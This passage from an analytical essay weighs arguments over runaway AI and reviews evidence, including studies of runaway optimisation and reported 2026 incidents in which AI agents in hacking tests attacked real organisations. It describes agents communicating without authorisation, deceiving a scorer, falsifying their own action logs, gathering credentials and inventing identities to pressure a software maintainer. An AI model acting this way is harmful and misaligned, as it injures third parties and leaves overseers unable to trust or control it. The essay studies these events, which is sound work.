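Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* makes an argument fairly close to the weak form. It accepts that existential risk "deserves some attention" but objects to fixating on it, and adds that apocalyptic fantasies can be useful to people who oppose proven ways of handling disruptive technology. Breakthrough Journal applies the complaint to both camps, arguing that their quarrel over doomsday and corporate conspiracies has overshadowed careful study of the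 risks themselves, including what criminals and governments could do with the software.

*Nature*'s editors and Marcus make much stronger claims. The editors said that talk of AI destroying humanity serves the companies' agenda and hinders effective regulation, and Marcus says that its net effect has been to enrich those companies. This version of the argument holds that such talk systematically draws attention, money or legislation away from present harms, which would receive substantially more of them if it stopped. Showing this would require evidence that journalists, funders and legislators did less about cases like Robert Williams's because they were focused on the risk of extinction.

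## The case that AI is an ordinary technology and can be governed as one

Other critics reject the runaway scenario itself, so it hardly matters to them whether talk of extinction distracts from other problems. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. He accepts that the software is powerful but thinks science fiction has taught people to fear it.

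Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt that anybody can estimate the probability of extinction, set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan discussed it again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in charge of it, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They don't consider it trivial, and they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. They leave military AI out of the argument because so much of it is classified, which is a large omission when the subject is catastrophe.

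### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual argument wrongly focuses on intelligence instead of power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people using AI. They doubt that the system would have an advantage in any useful sense.

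Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared sequence into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and try to ensure that a powerful machine has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, by keeping even a very capable system from acquiring much power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They dispute the premise of decisive capability, so they don't need to dispute the orthogonality thesis.

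"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to far outperform people only in a few tasks, such as chess, where fast calculation decides the result. It makes two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction bears on Bostrom's argument because he imagined a confined machine persuading people to release it.

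The claim that AI won't be much more persuasive than trained humans already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection in 2025, noting that people often give to charity of their own accord. Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading an engineer to release a dangerous system, which is what the paperclip scenario requires.

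The AI researcher Toby Walsh applies the point about power to paperclips. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, published after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, he ranks paperclips as the second least probable of five scenarios. He writes that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that if the machine got it, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He suggests thinking of data centres as the real version of the story, and points out that people are increasingly resisting them.

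Walsh is right that a clever plan still has to be carried out. But Bostrom's machine would act secretly or wait until nobody could stop it, and Walsh doesn't explain why it could never reach that point. His comparison with data centres can also be used to argue the opposite. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025, so local protests have not done much to slow the industry as a whole. A machine working through a rich company could use that company's lawyers and lobbyists.

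### Trust earned on smaller jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip example by imagining a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system without common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

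This refutes the version with the stationery company, in which the machine obeys a foolish order too faithfully. It works less well against a machine that understands exactly what people want but has a different goal. As the off-switch calculation showed, a maximiser that expects to lose a struggle has a good reason to cooperate, so a spotless record on small jobs would be little evidence of what it would do once it expected to win.

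Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider it an engineering problem that developers can address by looking inside a system, using other AI to detect deception, and placing further safeguards outside the system. It is unclear whether detection will keep pace with deception, and they offer reasons for hope more than evidence. Testing itself can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

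Narayanan and Kapoor call the paperclip scenario a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk is zero. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance, if nobody intervened, was either zero or 100 per cent, and further measurements settled which. A 10 per cent forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

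That is a good reason to fund the research, which they support, but not to neglect precautions in the meantime. Nobody could have dismissed the risk from the asteroid YR4 before astronomers measured its path, and an asteroid's path is much easier to measure than the goals of a machine that doesn't exist.

### Checkpoints on the way to a takeover

Sceptics such as Pinker expect people to have plenty of chances to stop a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues set out the fuller argument as five checkpoints. People would have to build the machine, give up control over the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he thought that AI posed an existential risk,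 mainly through deliberate misuse.

The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they would fail independently. Suppose people had an even chance of missing the danger at each of the five. If the failures were independent, people would miss it at all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But if a single weakness, such as an inability to tell when the machine was lying, would defeat every checkpoint, the chance of missing it at all five would be 50 per cent.

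Swoboda and colleagues in effect argue that the last four checkpoints share such a weakness, because all of them come after a superintelligence exists, and it would plan better than people. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons it had not been given, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also have become so entangled with banks and power grids that shutting it down would do enormous damage.

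This reply depends on the link between intelligence and power that Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Superior planning would have to succeed against governments and companies with capable AI of their own. If the machine were only somewhat better at planning than its opponents, the later checkpoints could still work.

Swoboda and colleagues think that not building the machine is the more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and developers have found abilities in their models that they did not expect. Competitors would also have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in 2023. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. This shows that a company can stop its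 own work, but not that its rivals would do the same.

### Human frailty

The related argument from human frailty is that correcting ordinary failings would make it unnecessary to plan for a machine takeover. This works only if AI can't cause a catastrophe without such failings. Walsh's CNA commentary also emphasises human failings. The scenario he thinks most likely resembles Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse, in which people ruin themselves with the help of AI.

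Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every AI catastrophe would need a human failing. Several research groups could each act sensibly, yet their combined results could produce a dangerous system. A defender of the argument can answer that it was careless to combine the results without enough thought. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce human frailty is too vague to follow.

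Swoboda and colleagues also question whether people can overcome these failings in time. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If experts of that standing can misjudge the danger, it's optimistic to expect ordinary managers and officials to get it right. Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they object to the conclusion that nothing else needs much attention.

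### Why change might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that people often run together: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting individuals or firms to use the product, and spreading its use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Each step can only happen so fast, for its own reasons. Electric generators had been in use for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and retrain workers.

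Caution further slows the development and use of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests some of its predictions were of cases doctors had already recognised. Developers couldn't let self-driving cars learn by crashing, so the cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself.

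The theory that AI is a normal technology is about its impact, and doesn't predict that its abilities will stop growing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, found it strange that their essay became more popular after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They wrote that a weak model doesn't confirm the theory and that a breakthrough wouldn't refute it.

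The philosopher Dan Williams doubts predictions of both extinction and slow change. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he expects AI to bring a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

### What the figures show about pace

Figures on adoption mostly favour Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More recent numbers also show gradual growth. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If growth stayed linear, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years.

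Big companies are expanding their use of AI faster, but with limited results so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

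A count of firms doesn't show how much each of them uses AI or what it trusts AI to do. An average also hides the industries that move fastest. And slow adoption is no protection against criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before they attack one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a follow-up from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

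The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has grown much faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours.

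Few employers would give unsupervised work to a person who succeeded only half the time, and the same concern applies to a model with that record. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. METR's tasks also have scorable results, whereas much professional work has no single right answer. So the figures can't show that an agent is ready to run a department or that anyone would let it.

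AI developers' own measures pose the most serious challenge to the theory of slow change. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If it were a share of working time, and AI did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster.

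Outside tests suggest that judgement is still a bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence about AI research in general, but they illustrate how a system can write excellent code and still reach conclusions that experts don't accept.

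AI companies may be the most important exception to slow adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That change took little more than a year, whereas electricity took decades to spread. A runaway system could develop inside one such company while most hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to buy AI, so adoption figures for the whole economy can't rule it out.

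### If AI improves itself

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI was nowhere close to improving itself without human help. They also argued that self-improvement wouldn't produce a superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI are external, such as the need for real-world experience, permission and trust, and a machine can't remove them by redesigning itself. They added in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement did arrive. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, put this condition in the main argument. He told a conference in July that the framework was correct unless something like self-improvement caused a break with the past, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

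Self-improvement might also be less explosive than Good supposed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the time needed for one cycle, in which AI helps to build its successor. Growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first cycle took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if training runs or chip deliveries, for example, meant that every cycle took at least three months, there could be at most four a year.

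Four cycles a year could still be alarming, because each might bring a larger improvement than the last, and the same paper shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce a machine superior in every field. These arguments mainly count against Bostrom's 2003 suggestion that the jump to superintelligence might take days, and neither sets a safe limit on what a superintelligent machine could do.

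### Resilience or restriction

The ordinary-technology view implies a policy of building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because somebody who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment. Their model is the internet, where society responded to computer worms with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers.

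In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who may hold powerful AI. Inspectors could try to control nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and they say rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To keep restrictions working, governments would need ever more authority over what people may publish. Restrictions would also leave many services dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as worms once spread through Windows computers.

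The disagreement is hard to settle by compromise because some measures help in one future and do harm in the other.

| Measure | If AI remains an ordinary technology | If a runaway superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Helps | Helps, unless the machine can defeat them |
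| Open models | Spreads the means of defence and limits concentration of power | Makes a dangerous system harder to contain |
| Licences for a few approved developers | Concentrates power and weakens competition | Makes dangerous projects easier to watch |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the measures that help whether or not AI develops as they expect. For now they would also cautiously promote open models, while preparing to change policy if their expectations prove wrong. This is the riskiest part of their programme, because models already released couldn't be withdrawn if the policy changed.

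Thompson (2026) asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal at all. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. They reply that such measures tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for crimes others might commit, and bypass ordinary lawmaking. Their best historical example is encryption. The American government tried to control it and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but encryption now protects online banking. They admit that society has accepted greater state powers at other times, as after terrorists began using dynamite.

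One can accept much of the programme without accepting the theory. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't prove that AI resembles earlier inventions. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries continued. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy even though it allows for much more advanced systems.

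AI can be treated as an ordinary technology and still be regulated. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance become far more important than catastrophe if they are right. They don't trust markets to prevent all of these harms. Among self-driving car companies, safety and commercial success have gone together, but social media companies prospered despite complaints about their products, partly because it was hard to prove what had caused the harm.

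A practical drawback of resilience is that many different bodies have to act. A president can restrict a company with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and schools takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government is not known for doing this well. Even on transparency and audits, which both camps support, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. They warn that governments that put off this work may have to impose the harsher restrictions anyway.

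## Do today's AI systems behave like paperclip maximisers?

A government deciding whether to restrict open models would like to know how likely a runaway system is. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the nearest thing to direct evidence is the behaviour of current models. Taken literally, the paperclip example predicts that a very capable system would have a single goal, protect it from change and pursue it without limit. It would also seek resources and its own survival as means to that goal, as instrumental convergence implies. Researchers look for early forms of this behaviour in current models, but the evidence can mislead in either direction. A model may misbehave in ways that better training would remove, or it may behave well only because it isn't yet capable of anything worse.

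### How a language model comes by its goals

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic train a language model rather than writing a final goal into it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, explains that developers choose an objective, which scores what the system does, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the score. The objective guides these adjustments, but the model need not contain a copy of it.

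Language models go through at least two stages of training, which *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes as the shared foundation of modern systems. In the first, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge amount of writing. In the second, people judge the model's answers, and the algorithm makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. For newer models, developers add long practice on tasks such as programming, where the model is rewarded if its work passes a test.

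Hubinger and his co-authors call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because people did the optimising when they designed it. A model that gives helpful answers might be like the bottle cap or like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and good behaviour alone doesn't show which.

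Training can produce something like a wrong goal. Developers usually reduce all their feedback to a single number, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and that number only approximates what they want. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two results. In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the measure but violates the spirit of the task, for instance by producing work that merely looks correct to its raters. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new conditions. Specification gaming resembles the stationery company's badly chosen goal, while goal misgeneralisation is closer to Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip example.

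Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to another. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as gaming the score for a poem, and afterwards expressed a desire for dictatorship or evaded shutdown. This is weak support for the prediction about survival, because evading shutdown as a side effect of learning to cheat is different from working out that survival helps to reach a goal. A model could be equally hard to switch off in either case.

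### Runaway behaviour in a very simple world

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested directly whether AI models would pursue a goal without limit. They had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, play four text-only games about managing resources. In the first, the model had to keep a randomly changing quantity close to a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. The second had two such quantities. In the third, the model divided ten units per step between two goods, each of which became less valuable as the model got more of it. In the fourth, the model had to harvest food without exhausting the supply. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time, and was told its reward after every step. Overshooting a target reduced the reward.

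Both models largely succeeded with one target. With two, they often started well and then fell into runaway behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise to 287 above its target by step 28. Starting at step 31, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 at a time. The second quantity ended nearly 11,000 above its target, while the first was only 3 away from its own.

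The game with two goods went wrong in a similar way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving all ten units to the first good by step 11, and it finished with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned the first good by step 6 in one run with the hint.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these runs to the paperclip maximiser. The runs look similar because the models went on doing more of something, but Bostrom's machine is extremely good at achieving its goal, whereas these models missed reward they could have earned. If the value of each good had grown with the square root of its amount, for example, an even split in Haiku's run would have been worth about 10 per cent more than the lopsided one. GPT-4o mini moved further from its target with almost every extra dose.

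Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, which would fit the way GPT-4o mini kept adding five more units than the time before. It may fall back on an assumption, learned in training, that more is always better. It may be unable to track two objectives at once, or long repetition may push it into a state a little like human stress or boredom. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is a lack of ability or something deeper.

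The paper also presents selected examples without total scores, and some runs stayed on target to the end, so it is unclear how common the failures were. The models were small and are now old. The games included nothing to seize and nobody to resist, so they couldn't test whether the models would seek resources or survival. The results do show that a model can understand a limit and later ignore it. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a similar concern about the environment, arguing that a model that protects living things in simple ethical dilemmas might not when it has a quota to meet or its operators threaten to decommission it.

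More realistic tests have produced less orderly failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with when a model ran out of room for its records, so a simple lack of memory doesn't explain them.

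### Consistently wrong or just a mess?

A machine can fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. Several of them worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a machine's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average, calculated as their mean squared distance from it. Suppose several machines each get an order for exactly 100 paperclips and fill it twice.

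| Machine | Paperclips made | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 110 and 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Mixed | 104 and 116 | 110 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| Improved | 100 and 102 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The steady machine and the erratic one have the same total error, but only the steady one behaves as if it had a different target. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". If advanced AI will resemble the paperclip maximiser, this share should be low when a system fails at a difficult task.

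Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When asked the same question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

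The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. This comes close to building an optimiser on purpose. As model size increased, the ability to identify the correct target improved faster than the ability to keep moving towards it.

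Hägele and colleagues suggest a reason for this, though they didn't test it. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave would amount to optimising one fixed thing, so developers should expect to work hard to get an optimiser. Small deviations also build up over a long task unless something corrects them. One correction is to average several attempts. If the mixed machine in the table averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 36 to 9, but its bias would stay the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions, such as sending an email or destroying a file, can't be undone.

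They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble "industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to what will go wrong, although an industrial accident can still kill many people.

Several critics on LessWrong think the conclusion goes too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper blurs it with the everyday one. In the table, for example, the improved machine is much closer to its target than the mixed machine on both runs, yet its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues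 that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

In one exchange, a critic described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 and asked whether its enormous "incoherence" should reassure anybody. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. That is reasonable if researchers are measuring the right thing, but the critics have a point, because the formula measures how a system misses a target that the experimenters chose, not how competently it could pursue a target of its own.

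The formula also handles occasional runaways badly, because it can rate them as mostly incoherent even when they all go the same way. A machine that hits its target in seven runs out of ten and overshoots by 100 in the other three has an average overshoot of 30. Its bias² is 900 and its variance is 2,100, which makes it 70 per cent incoherent. If it overshot in only one run in a hundred, it would be 99 per cent incoherent. This may explain why BioBlue's failures look systematic and those in "The Hot Mess of AI" look random. Whether a run goes wrong can be close to chance, even though the runs that do go wrong follow a pattern.

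Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so the goal the models trained on was about the same as the goal people intended. They expect that when developers specify a goal badly, that mistake will account for a growing share of the remaining error as models improve. Their results therefore do little to answer Bostrom's original worry, which was about a big mistake in designing the goal.

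### The attack on Hugging Face

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. These attacks provide evidence that no laboratory game can, because the agents were far more capable than those in the games and could take real things.

The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from 26 August. OpenAI had set its agents a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged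 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags by cheating. But they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent obtained its flag, so they expected it to disqualify them and looked for ways to deceive it.

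Accounts of the motive have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, OpenAI still named the search for solutions as a main reason for the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had.

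According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

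METR's findings about motive rest mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which is useful evidence but may not fully record what caused their actions. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing these terms and called for the access and editorial independence that US plane crash investigators have.

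### Checking the attack against the predictions

The agents did not have one stable goal that they protected. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but had since "diverged" into work for the swarm. Another hesitated because it was about to do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A paperclip maximiser would be unlikely to let another agent's message redirect it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

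The prediction that an AI would pursue its goal without limit fits the evidence much better. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they weren't sure the scorer would accept it. Bostrom's imagined machine keeps counting its paperclips after making exactly a million for a similar reason. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned more.

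OpenAI reports that some agents also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group later. This resembles the break-ins that Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But these agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was also the skill being tested. It would be stronger evidence if an agent doing routine office work collected passwords in a similar way.

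Survival seems to have mattered little to them. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents with little budget left. This counts against the popular picture of a machine that fights to stay switched on, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because Bostrom allowed in 2012 that software with many copies might not care about any particular one.

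METR also looked for concealment and found that at least a fifth of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent falsified parts of it, though METR saw this only in small tests. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people at OpenAI, but the falsified records could also have misled a human investigator who relied on them.

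OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During one of the training runs that led to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training process then rewarded some of this. The agents also communicated with each other without authorisation more often. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to seek a passing result by any means, which is a kind of misalignment, but a much less exotic one than wanting to make paperclips.

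### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were affected, or about one in 23,500.

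In each case the model was trying to win a capture-the-flag exercise and at first wrongly believed that its targets were part of a simulation. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the three models behaved differently once they saw evidence that the targets were real. Mistaking real targets for simulated ones is a much more ordinary problem than having the wrong final goal, but it can't excuse a model that carries on after the mistake becomes apparent. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) adds that two of the three victims hadn't noticed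 anything.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The comparison is rough because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

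In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

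AISI believes that the agents did all this to complete the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which is an apt name for doing what was asked by means nobody would have agreed to.

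### Early runaway behaviour or corporate negligence

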